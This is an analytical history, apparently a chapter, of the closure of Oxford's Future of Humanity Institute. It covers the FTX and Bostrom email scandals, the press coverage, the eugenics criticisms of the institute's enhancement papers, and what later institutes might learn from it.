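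Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced plans to house a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty. The lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that the university meant it to replace FHI with entirely new staff, but he gives no evidence of this, and a new lab might well need less administration than FHI had. Still, the Faculty evidently had room for another research group, and it went on housing GPI. If Bostrom reported the conversation accurately, "bandwidth" probably meant that Oxford no longer thought FHI was worth the effort of running.

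## What part did the Bostrom email and the FTX collapse play?

Two scandals affected FHI between the freeze of late 2020 and the Faculty's decision three years later to let the remaining contracts lapse. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, exposing the fraud of a donor whom many longtermists had counted on. Two months later Bostrom published a racist email he had written as a student. Both damaged FHI's reputation, but whether either contributed to the closure is less clear. Oxford mentioned neither in its statement on the closure and, according to Bostrom, denied that the email had played any part.

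### A summer in the Bahamas

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX from the Bahamas, where he and his allies were planning their giving. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling back and forth to the islands. Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

Ough doesn't say which FHI staff went or what they did there, and he reports no grant from Bankman-Fried to the institute. The fundraising freeze would have made a grant hard to accept. FHI's links with Bankman-Fried therefore look more like personal ties and hopes of funding than dependence on his money. Those hopes may still have mattered, because a donor that rich could have paid for the group to continue outside Oxford.

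Ough dates FTX's collapse to October 2022 in both his article and his book, but the company stopped customers' withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The mistake makes the gap between the two scandals look longer than it was, though it doesn't change their order.

Ough writes that the fraud damaged the reputations of Bankman-Fried's allies, among whom he counts FHI, but he gives no example of anything the institute lost as a result. In the book, he adds that "one can imagine the disgruntlement" in the Ryle room, where the Faculty had once interviewed Sandberg for his job. He is guessing at how the philosophers reacted and quotes none of them.

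GPI's survival counts against the idea that the FTX collapse caused FHI's closure. One of GPI's researchers was William MacAskill, who founded the effective altruism movement with Ord. He had known Bankman-Fried for years and advised FTX's charitable fund, so he was much closer to the scandal than anyone at FHI seems to have been. If embarrassment over FTX had decided the matter, the Faculty would have had at least as much reason to close GPI, but it kept GPI when FHI closed.

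### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London who occasionally posted to the Extropians' mailing list, where members were discussing offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, reproduces most of his email. He said he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective way of thinking and speaking", and that the more repugnant a statement was the better, so long as it was logically correct. His example was the claim that Black people are more stupid than white people, about which he wrote, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

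He added that he didn't dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought their average IQ was probably lower than that of humanity in general, though he acknowledged that he might have the facts wrong. He argued that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and illustrated this with an imagined outburst containing a racial slur. He thought it "laudable" to accustom people to offensive truths but warned that doing so outside the list might be ineffective and cause "some personal damage".

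Bostrom used the slur to illustrate how others would misunderstand him, but he stated the claim about intelligence as his own view. His 2023 apology addressed the slur much more clearly than the claim.

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a prominent critic of the movement, found the message in the list's archives. Bostrom learned that it was about to come out and published it first, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. Sandberg shared the document on Twitter, which Bostrom doesn't use. (Ough's book says Torres found the email seventeen years after Bostrom sent it, but the gap was more than 26.)

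*Apology for an Old Email* begins with the person who was searching the email list's archives. Before discussing his own message, Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had stayed buried, and that he feared "smear campaigns". He then wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," called the use of the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised at the time, within 24 hours.

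He also said the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". The word "then" is hard to reconcile with his statement in 1996 that he thought the sentence was true. He didn't explain, but perhaps he meant that the message misrepresented his attitude to Black people, or that he had been exaggerating to provoke.

Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this a moral travesty and listed charities he had supported that work against it. He then asked whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, but said this was not his area of expertise and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors "play any role".

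In his apology, Bostrom accepted that social conditions cause some differences in ability, but he took no position on whether genes do too and didn't say whether he still believed his claim about average IQ. This can be read as ordinary modesty in someone who isn't a geneticist, although he showed no such modesty when he made the claim in 1996 and was no more of an expert then. It can also be read as a refusal, in an apology for a racist statement, to reject the idea that some races are innately less intelligent.

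Bostrom then discussed eugenics, which he doesn't appear to have mentioned in the email. He opposed it "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements. This was consistent with his published work on human enhancement, but it was a strange subject to bring up in an apology for a racist email, and it helped critics such as Torres who traced longtermism to eugenics.

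### Oxford's response

A university spokesperson told Cherwell that Oxford and the Faculty were investigating, and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty's board said in its own statement that the Faculty was committed to academic freedom of speech and did not moderate its members' opinions, but expected certain standards of behaviour and had no room for hate speech. The board rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" in which Bostrom had first expressed them.

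The board's condemnation of Bostrom's views is a rare public comment from the Faculty on anyone at FHI. It came while the investigation was still going on, though nobody disputed that he had written the email. The board also referred to views in his apology without specifying which it rejected. It may have meant his silence on genes, but it can hardly have meant his criticism of unequal healthcare.

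The chair of the board sent the statement to every philosophy student, along with advice on where to find support, and the Faculty planned a meeting on racial equity. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy, told Cherwell it felt as though the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Joyce Ekakoro, a philosophy, politics and economics student, said the email had tainted her time at Oxford. The Faculty now had to answer to its own students for FHI's director, whereas FHI's earlier quarrels, over hiring, forms and money, had given undergraduates little reason to care.

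### A divided movement

The Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, responded just as quickly. On 12 January, Shakeel Hashim, who managed its communications, issued a one-paragraph statement on its behalf, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). He began by saying that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally, and he condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

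Habryka replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism was pretending to speak for a whole community and had misdescribed its beliefs. In one archived copy of the page, his objection has 177 points and the statement has five. One of the centre's leaders later explained that the statement had started as a quote for journalists, and that posting it on the forum had been a mistake. The leader apologised for the format and lack of nuance, but the centre did not withdraw its condemnation.

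The FTX collapse probably made the argument worse. One commenter wrote that trust had already suffered when people leaked private messages to reporters afterwards, and that the centre was now publicly turning on one of the movement's founding figures. Another replied that trust shouldn't mean staying silent about a leader's bad behaviour.

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's apology concerned what it left unclear. In *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a forum contributor wrote that the apology read like damage control by someone who might still hold some of the old views, and that the passage on genes sounded like "a dog-whistle". A commenter on the linkpost couldn't tell whether Bostrom thought the email was wrong or merely bad publicity. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then acting director of the Cambridge centre he had helped start, tweeted that he was "profoundly disappointed" not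 to see a clear disavowal of "race science".

The most careful criticism came from a commenter called titotal, who accepted that Bostrom hadn't claimed a genetic cause. Titotal put the gap in average test scores between Black and white Americans at 9 to 15 points and cited research in which adoption raised poor children's scores by 12 to 18. If changing a child's environment can have an effect that large, the gap doesn't require a genetic explanation. Titotal thought Bostrom was wrong to write about the uncertainty without being forcefully anti-racist, because racists exploit any doubt about the causes and some had already used the controversy to recruit.

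Bostrom also had many defenders. Some said he was right to express no opinion outside his field. Others complained that critics accused him of using the slur again when he had only quoted his old message. That is fair, although he could have censored the word, as Cherwell did. One commenter, who described themselves as Black and Nigerian, wrote in response to Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of him. They were relieved that he hadn't replaced his real views with more acceptable ones.

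This last defence and the harshest criticism both assume that the passage on genes is a sign of an unpopular belief, though Bostrom said only that the question was outside his expertise and didn't particularly interest him.

A contributor to *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* took a middle position. They were glad that Bostrom hadn't adjusted his beliefs under social pressure, but wouldn't want anyone who made such crude, unqualified statements to lead an institute concerned with humanity's future. They added that they weren't judging Bostrom as he was in 2023.

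Votes on the EA Forum suggest that Bostrom had many critics and many defenders there. On the forum's *Bostrom apology* topic page, Banu's critical post has 231 points, and a post defending Bostrom by a user called Cinera has 156. The scores are only a rough guide to opinion, because readers also vote on how well a post is argued.

### An institute without its director

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation, but Ough doesn't say when the suspension began. An anonymous forum post of 4 March 2023, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, mentions the investigation but not a suspension, so either he hadn't yet been suspended or few people knew. Bostrom returned to work in August, so he was away for seven months at most.

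The terms of Bostrom's suspension cut him off from FHI entirely. According to the anonymous post, the institute's website no longer listed anyone under "Research Support", so there was almost nobody left to deal with Oxford in his place. Some research continued, and Sandberg mentions a 2023 workshop in Oxford that brought back many participants from FHI's 2007 meeting on whole brain emulation.

The affair also led at least one researcher to leave FHI. Jonas Sandbrink, whom the anonymous author describes as the last full-time member of the biosecurity group, resigned over what he called the director's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" on matters of social justice and basic decency. A former employee who pointed to Sandbrink's tweets was struck by his remarks on mentorship, so the email may not have been his only reason for leaving. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

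The March post argued that Bostrom should give up the directorship but keep his professorship and continue his research at FHI. In its view, the apology had confirmed that he was unsuited to running an institute, because he had apparently published it without asking anyone for advice. The post also claimed that Bostrom's micromanagement had driven out between five and ten administrators in a decade, but it named none of them, so the number can't be checked. The claim fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's memory of disputes over fonts and cups better than Singh's account of a director whom staff hardly ever disturbed.

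People who had worked at FHI disagreed in their replies. The former employee who mentioned mentorship called the apology "the last nail in the coffin" for any hope of making the institute more diverse under Bostrom. Another commenter said that everyone they knew who had recently worked there wanted him to step down but felt uncomfortable saying so. But a research scholar from 2018 to 2020 said they had never heard anyone at FHI suggest that he step down. Both accounts could be right, since the scholar left before or around the start of the freeze.

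Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he had never seen or heard racist views at FHI between 2011 and 2015 and would have left if he had. He didn't take a side on whether Bostrom should go, but suggested appointing a second director with real authority. Habryka thought Bostrom was irreplaceable. He wrote that if FHI could no longer work properly inside Oxford, it would be better to close it in an orderly way than to hand it to someone else. The university closed FHI thirteen months later, though not in the way he had proposed.

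The anonymous author also worried about funders, and quoted tweets by Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, about the need for great care in discussing race and intelligence. But the author offered no evidence that any funder had withdrawn. FHI's fundraising was already frozen, so a donor's disapproval would have had little immediate effect.

### What the investigation found

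The university gave Bostrom its conclusion on 10 August 2023. Ough quotes one sentence from it, in which the university tells Bostrom that it doesn't regard him as a racist or believe he has racist opinions, and judges his apology sincere. Bostrom later added a longer excerpt to the apology on his website. In that excerpt, the university also credits him with acknowledging the distress he had caused and beginning a process of "deep and meaningful reflection", which included educating himself.

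The full finding doesn't appear to be public. Bostrom chose the published excerpt, which contains an ellipsis, so readers can't tell whether the university also criticised him or attached conditions to his return. The excerpt doesn't contradict Oxford's January statement, in which the university condemned what he wrote in 1996, because the finding concerned his beliefs in 2023.

The excerpt also does not address whether Bostrom was fit to run FHI. The finding answered people who thought he was a racist, whether or not they accepted it, but the sincerity of his apology was irrelevant to those who thought it had shown poor judgement in a director.

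### What the dates can settle

Neither scandal started FHI's decline. As one commenter on the March post wrote, FHI "was dying before the apology". The freeze began about two years before FTX failed and more than two years before the email surfaced. Dafoe's group and Cotton-Barratt had left by then, and most of the fall in headcount had already happened. Nobody has suggested that the Faculty knew about the email before January 2023.

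It is less clear from the dates whether the email contributed to the closure. In late 2023, within a few months of Bostrom's return, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. This timing is only weak evidence of a connection, because the contracts were short and the Faculty would have had to decide about them eventually. Another commenter had written in March that the university was already making it hard for FHI to renew contracts. If so, Oxford was letting the institute decline well before the formal decision, though it isn't clear whether this began before the email came out.

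The Faculty moved to end the contracts even after the investigation had cleared Bostrom, so the main obstacle to FHI's survival was probably the older quarrel over how it was run rather than the email. However, clearing Bostrom in a private letter may have done little to win back students and colleagues whom the email had appalled.

If Bostrom reports the denial accurately, the email was not an official reason for the closure, but it may still have influenced the decision. The university had just cleared Bostrom of racism, so it had good reason not to cite the same email against his institute, whatever individual philosophers thought of him. Someone deciding whether FHI was worth more administrative effort could easily have been less generous after January 2023 without ever mentioning the email. The denial also doesn't cover FTX, and Ough doesn't report that Bostrom asked about it.

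The email could also have harmed FHI by delaying negotiations. The anonymous author claimed that the Faculty had frozen hiring until FHI resolved its administrative problems. If that is right, FHI needed a director who could negotiate, and for up to seven months it didn't have one. Any college or faculty that considered taking FHI in during those months would also have had to take on a director under investigation for racism.

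The scandal may have helped to keep Bostrom in charge. One commenter had heard from several people that he might otherwise have considered stepping down, but that this had become less likely after the apology. The account is second-hand but plausible, since resigning during the scandal would have looked like an admission of guilt. If the commenter was right, the scandal also removed one possible way of repairing relations with the Faculty.

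## How did newspapers and outside critics tell the story?

Journalists who covered the closure in April 2024 had little information. FHI had published a statement and a report, and Oxford commented in a few sentences without giving a reason. Several writers made up for this by writing about things readers might already know about, such as Elon Musk's money, Bankman-Fried's fraud and Bostrom's 1996 email.

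The Guardian named Musk in the headline of its 19 April news report, and the Oxford Times mentioned him in its opening sentence, before naming the institute. 404 Media, a technology news site, described FHI as an organisation that studied the dangers of AI, leaving out its work on pandemics, human enhancement and much else. The student newspaper Cherwell put an accusation in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. In Nature, Adam (2024) used the headline of *Future of Humanity Institute shuts* to ask what would come next for research on the "deep future", focusing on the field rather than the institute's founder.

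Two specialist outlets also offered explanations. The bioethics newsletter BioEdge published *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that had criticised Bostrom's support for genetic enhancement since at least 2006, published *End of the Future of Humanity*.

| Outlet | What it stresses | Main sources on the closure | Cause it suggests |
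|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Fear of AI | FHI's website | Trouble with the Faculty |
| Oxford Times | Musk's funding | Sandberg's report, Bostrom's statement to the Guardian, a university spokesperson | Faculty bureaucracy |
| Cherwell | Eugenics | FHI's website, Sandberg's report, a university spokesperson | Bureaucracy, followed by a list of scandals |
| BioEdge | FHI's influence and what went wrong | FHI's website | FTX and the email |
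| Center for Genetics and Society | Enhancement and racism | Sandberg's report, the Guardian | FTX |

### How a quarrel over administration became a scandal

The most memorable phrase in the press coverage, "death by bureaucracy", came from Bostrom's statement to the Guardian. In the passage the Oxford Times reprinted, he says the pressure to conform came "eventually", which implies that FHI was once free of it. He accuses nobody by name, and his remark that most of FHI's researchers weren't philosophers suggests a poor fit with the Faculty of Philosophy more than a plot against FHI.

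The same article quotes Sandberg on "suffocation" and the website on "headwinds". All three sources came from FHI, though readers could easily take them for independent ones. Cherwell attributed "headwinds" to Bostrom and printed "pressure to conform" without mentioning the Guardian.

The articles make Musk seem a much bigger donor than he was. Cherwell writes that he gave £1 million in 2015, and BioEdge that he gave FHI more than $1 million. The Oxford Times is more careful and says FHI received part of a £1 million grant from an international programme. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded grants to many researchers, including those at FHI. None of the three articles mentions Open Philanthropy, which later promised FHI more than ten times what it received through these grants. Musk was famous and had praised both *Superintelligence* and longtermism,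 so readers could learn something about FHI's admirers from the mention of him, but very little about its funding.

In his newsletter that April, the political scientist Daniel Drezner suggested that very rich people are free to worry about the far future because nearer-term shocks hardly affect them. He treated FHI's closure as a sign that the institutes they fund were running into trouble. His argument may explain why such donors liked FHI's subject, but it doesn't explain the closure, because FHI had money it couldn't spend.

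Oxford's press office gave out two different statements. The Oxford Times printed one, and the other went to Cherwell. The philosophy blog Daily Nous also obtained the Cherwell version, which calls the closure a "difficult decision" and thanks the research team. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called that version a "non-statement", which is fair, since neither version gives a reason or identifies who made the decision. The Oxford Times nevertheless reported as fact that the Faculty had shut FHI down.

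With no official reason available, BioEdge guessed that the FTX fraud "may have had something to do with it" and named the email as another possible cause. The Center for Genetics and Society thought it not "much of a stretch" to suppose that Bankman-Fried's disgrace had affected Oxford's attitude. Both marked these as guesses, but neither mentioned the 2020 freeze. That omission makes FHI's trouble seem to have started only after the scandals, so the guesses look much stronger than they are. BioEdge also writes that Oxford "announced" in late 2023 that it would not renew the contracts. There is no sign of a public announcement, and some FHI staff learned of the closure only the following spring.

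The press reported on FTX and the email, which Sandberg had left out. Cherwell, the student paper, also quoted Sandberg's admission that FHI had put too little into university politics, so its readers had at least a hint that the institute might share the blame. The Oxford Times omitted the admission and reported his complaint about the Faculty instead.

The coverage was less fair to Bostrom. Cherwell, BioEdge and the Center for Genetics and Society all omit that Oxford had investigated him and concluded that he didn't hold racist views. The Center also writes that he "apparently" still believed the claim about race and intelligence in his email. These writers may not have known of Oxford's finding. They also couldn't have known much about the private details of the quarrel, such as Cotton-Barratt's letter or the attempts to move FHI elsewhere, which Ough didn't report until that November.

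### "Eugenics on steroids"

Cherwell attributes its headline phrase to Torres, the critic who found Bostrom's email, and says Torres was denouncing FHI's work, but doesn't say where. Fifteen months earlier, Torres had used the phrase about longtermism in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The other phrase Cherwell quotes, "noxious ideology", was also about longtermism. Torres may well have said the same of FHI by 2024, but their published argument was about a movement much larger than the institute.

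Torres knew that movement well, having considered themselves a longtermist until about 2019. They knew FHI less well but had spent four days there as a visiting researcher in 2017. The essay appeared on 23 January 2023 as the first in Torres's series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

Torres makes two main claims. The first is that the racist, xenophobic, classist and ableist attitudes behind twentieth-century eugenics are common among longtermists. The second is that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be close to what the old eugenicists wanted, with less liberty, more inequality and more entrenched white supremacy. Torres argues for the first claim and leaves the argument for the second to a later article. The "steroids" are the posthuman part of the programme. Earlier eugenicists hoped to improve the human stock, whereas Torres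 thinks longtermists would happily create a new and superior one.

The evidence about FHI's own people varies in strength. In his 2002 paper on existential risk, published three years before FHI existed, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Torres is right that this worry has an ugly history. It helped to motivate forced sterilisation and immigration restrictions. But Torres leaves out the end of the passage, where Bostrom noted that IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century and said he thought evolution too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtook it. He raised the danger mainly to set it aside.

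Bostrom and Sandberg returned to the subject in a book chapter, writing that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". Torres checked their three references, all from the 1970s and 1980s, and found that one reports that nonwhite Americans had more children and lower test scores than white Americans. This is a more serious criticism, because it concerns FHI's director and its longest-serving researcher, who should have known how such a source would look. Citing it doesn't show that they accepted a genetic explanation for the difference. The same is true of a chapter by Sandberg and Savulescu that took figures on IQ and social problems from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that became notorious for its treatment of race.

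Torres also argues from the origins of transhumanism, which the biologist Julian Huxley promoted while he was a leading eugenicist. Huxley wrote of humanity "consciously fulfilling its real destiny", and Ord uses strikingly similar language in *The Precipice* about fulfilling humanity's potential. But people can hold a view without sharing the prejudices of those who first held it, and by Torres's own account Huxley had already concluded in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism.

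Much of the remaining evidence has little to do with FHI. Torres discusses Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, the podcaster Sam Harris and the philosopher Peter Singer, none of whom was on its staff. Critics had some reason to connect the institute with longtermism. An essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes longtermism's champions as a group of effective altruists, "many affiliated with" FHI. But an accusation against longtermists in general doesn't automatically apply to everyone who worked on pandemics or AI at the institute.

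The Truthdig essay also describes how Bostrom learned that his email was about to surface. Torres had asked Sandberg whether the email was genuine, and Sandberg apparently warned Bostrom. Torres suggests that Bostrom brought up eugenics in his apology because Torres was planning a series on the subject.

### The reversal test

FHI's research on enhancement is a more direct test of the charge. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) asked whether making people more intelligent would have good consequences overall. They assumed a safe and affordable method, such as genetic engineering, and suspected that many people oppose such enhancement out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things are.

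One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Of customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their unreliable service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. Both groups were judging the same options, so many customers seem to have preferred whatever they were used to.

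Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by reversing the question. They ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Most people would say no. But people who reject both changes are committed to the view that human intelligence happens to be at or near its best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and it is up to them to explain it.

The test works well against some objections. The bioethicist Søren Holm had suggested that greater intelligence would bring little benefit if everyone had it, because nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else. If intelligence were useful only for gaining an advantage over others, making everybody less intelligent would do no harm, and hardly anyone believes this.

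A second version of the test deals with the worry that change itself has drawbacks. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is going to damage everyone's brain, and society uses gene therapy to make up for the loss. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Anyone who still prefers the old level should be willing to put something in the water to restore it. If they aren't, it is hard to see why they opposed the original increase.

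Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement, judged by its consequences, is very strong, but they don't claim to have refuted every objection. In a passage that LessWrong's entry *Reversal test* reproduces, they say opponents can often meet the challenge by giving a good reason for the status quo. They also leave open whether some ways of enhancing people are wrong regardless of their results.

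This leaves out much of what worries Torres. A person could agree that higher intelligence would be good for humanity and still object to who would get it, who would decide which traits count as improvements, and how society would treat people without them. The reversal test is about how much of a trait is best, so it doesn't address those objections. But the argument doesn't depend on race, and Bostrom and Ord don't propose that anyone control who has children.

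### Choosing among embryos

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considers how couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), who often produce several embryos, might select among them for intelligence. If a genetic test could predict intelligence, doctors could implant the embryo with the highest score. The paper lists both authors under FHI, but according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Carl Shulman co-wrote it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, a Californian institute that studies AI risk. Some of the credit or blame for the paper therefore belongs outside FHI.

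The expected gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how many there are. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If *m* is how far the best of *n* embryos lies above the average, measured in standard deviations, then:

expected gain = 7.5 × *m*

| Embryos to choose from | *m* | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
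| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |

The benefit grows more slowly than the number of embryos. Going from 10 to 100 adds only about seven points, and few couples could produce nearly that many. The figures also assume a much better genetic test than any that existed in 2014. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* therefore predicts, in its journal abstract, effects over the next 50 years that are "significant (but likely not drastic)".

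Torres doesn't mention this finding and instead reports that the paper foresees gains of up to 130 points. That is accurate, but the figure refers to a different scenario, in which scientists would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and select again. Ten rounds would then take far less time than ten human generations. Shulman and Bostrom gave 130 points as an upper limit, and nobody had made the technique work in humans. It is still reasonable to judge the paper partly by this possibility, since they thought it could lead to very large changes.

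### Choice and coercion

The usual defence of such research is that parents would choose enhancement for their own children, whereas eugenicists used the state to decide who could have children. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned that coercion and rejected the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind it. The two papers are about voluntary enhancement, which is importantly different from forced sterilisation.

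Critics answer that eugenics was not always coercive. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres explains that "positive" eugenics encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, for example through voluntary "fitter family" contests in the United States. "Negative" eugenics tried to stop other people from reproducing, and led to the sterilisations. If the word covers both, parents who choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence are practising a kind of eugenics, even if no official is involved.

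Torres developed the argument with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, her summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which relied on controlling who had children, from a second wave that would use genetic technology. They think the second inherited the first's discriminatory ideals. *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, extends the claim to AI and traces much of the motivation for building human-level AI to the same tradition. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

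Parents' choices can also be less free than they look. If most parents selected their embryos, those who declined might fear that their children would fall behind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that some countries might offer inducements to use genetic selection, and that other countries would then feel pressure to follow. He also imagined governments selecting for obedience. He was predicting these things, not recommending them, but they show that a technology parents adopt voluntarily could end up serving a state.

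Defenders think the comparison is misleading. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an EA Forum post, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but accepts that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the same magazine as Ough's history, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, given how loosely its seven parts are connected.

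Part of this disagreement is about the word "eugenics", which fairly describes embryo selection for intelligence if it is defined broadly enough to include voluntary choices. But most readers of a headline will think of forced sterilisation and the Nazis, and FHI's papers on enhancement defended neither. The critics still need to show that voluntary selection would lead to similar injustice. Their points about inequality and social pressure are a reasonable start, but they are predictions about how societies would use the technology, and they would apply to any clinic that offered it.

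There is little reason to think FHI's views on enhancement led Oxford to close it. The institute's work on enhancement was already winding down by 2010, although the embryo paper came out four years later. The Faculty also housed the Uehiro Centre and kept it, even though the Centre's founding director, Savulescu, argued that parents have a moral reason to select the child with the best prospects. That claim is at least as bold as anything in the two FHI papers.

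## Could such an institute have lasted inside a university?

The Faculty evidently tolerated a philosopher as bold as Savulescu, so FHI's ideas alone probably didn't cause its closure. Former members and their friends have looked for lessons mainly in how Bostrom ran the institute and where he based it. Some think FHI could have stayed in Oxford if it had treated its host better, while others think fitting in would have ruined the research. Comparisons with similar institutes might help, but most of these people wrote before the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed in July 2025. GPI belonged to the same Faculty, and Ough described it in 2024 as a survivor.

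### Advice for the next founder

FHI used to host delegations of civil servants who wanted to learn how to set up high-performing research institutions in their own countries. At the end of his report, Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to use short contracts and light management, tolerate eccentrics, and put a "protective bubble" around them to keep out as much university bureaucracy as possible. He also thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a big grant.

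FHI's history partly supports him on money. A small three-year grant was enough to start the institute, but its largest grant couldn't keep it going once it was unable to hire.

The advice on politics is harder to follow. In explaining what made FHI special, Sandberg lists "organizational politics" among the things it played down. On the previous page, he names neglect of university politics as one of its failures and warns founders not to ignore such politics. Both points can be right if someone other than the researchers handles the politics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did when he met the Faculty's head of administration every month. This fits Sandberg's advice to find friendly "bridgebuilders", though he doesn't say whether they should be on the institute's staff.

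The anonymous member he quotes on FHI's "secret sauce" doubts that any recipe would work without the right people and culture. But the member thinks that FHI's culture has spread among effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and that FHI proved such an institute is possible.

The member is probably right about what made FHI productive, but less so about what kept it running. Several of the same people moved to Trajan House, a building full of like-minded organisations, and the seminars still tailed off. The member also says that shielding good people from constraints can help them. At FHI, operations staff did much of that shielding by working punishing hours, so a founder who relied on talent and culture would still need someone to do that work.

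Sandberg concludes that founders should first ask which important topics their organisation should aim at. By that standard, a direct copy of FHI would be hard to justify. In 2005 very few people studied existential risk for a living. Twenty years later, dozens of FHI alumni were working at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. FHI looked for questions that others had neglected, so a new institute in the same spirit should probably study a different subject.

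### Independence or cooperation

The sharpest disagreement about FHI's relations with Oxford came on the EA Forum, after Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed Bostrom for managing them badly. Habryka replied that he was very glad Bostrom had not followed the path Ó hÉigeartaigh took at Cambridge with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He wrote that organisations in FHI's position easily give in to pressure and become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He was inclined to see FHI as a success because it had resisted that pressure for so long.

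Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that independence is hard to maintain under such pressure, and that Bostrom had sometimes really suffered for it. But he thought Habryka was conflating separate issues. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience, FHI's fights over procedure often had little to do with protecting its intellectual vision. He wrote that Bostrom had "a pretty sweet setup at Oxford", with the power to do something unusual and people working extremely hard to help him, and that to some degree he "blew it". He argued that Bostrom had chosen Oxford and benefited from its name, so he should have learned to work within its limits or moved FHI elsewhere.

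Most of FHI's known offences support this distinction. Using Outlook or filling in a risk assessment before a trip doesn't affect anyone's ideas. But if Oxford's hiring rules kept out senior people from other disciplines, as Sandberg says, then accepting those rules did change the research. A more cooperative FHI could have followed the rules on email and travel and argued only about hiring.

Habryka also conceded that he couldn't rule out that FHI owed its success to people like Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn rather than to Bostrom. Flynn's comments support that possibility. He wrote that listening respectfully, expressing gratitude and avoiding unnecessary blame were a core part of how the operations staff had kept FHI alive for so long. If he is right, FHI lasted partly because some of its staff were cooperating with Oxford all along.

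Habryka offered little evidence against the Cambridge centres. When another commenter challenged him, he said he wasn't obliged to make a full case for every negative opinion, and pointed to his 2019 critique of an article by the centres' leaders, though he had since changed his mind about parts of the critique. Sandberg's report gives some reason to doubt the "hollow shell" description. It counts *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, among FHI's policy work, and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was one of that report's eleven authors.

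Both men had a stake in the answer. Habryka's organisation had proposed a successor to FHI outside any university, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had spent much of his career building university centres. The argument may also have made the history of FHI harder to write. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he had raised specific points about matters he knew firsthand, and had been told that his career's work was bad for the world. He found this upsetting and expected to be more hesitant to criticise the movement's "sacred cows". Other former staff with similar views may have kept quiet.

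### GPI, Cambridge and GovAI

| Organisation | Host | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Closed in April 2024, after more than 18 years |
| GPI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | January 2018 | Closed in July 2025, after seven and a half years |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge | 2012 | Outlived FHI |
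| GovAI | FHI until 2021, then none | 2017 | Still active in 2025 |

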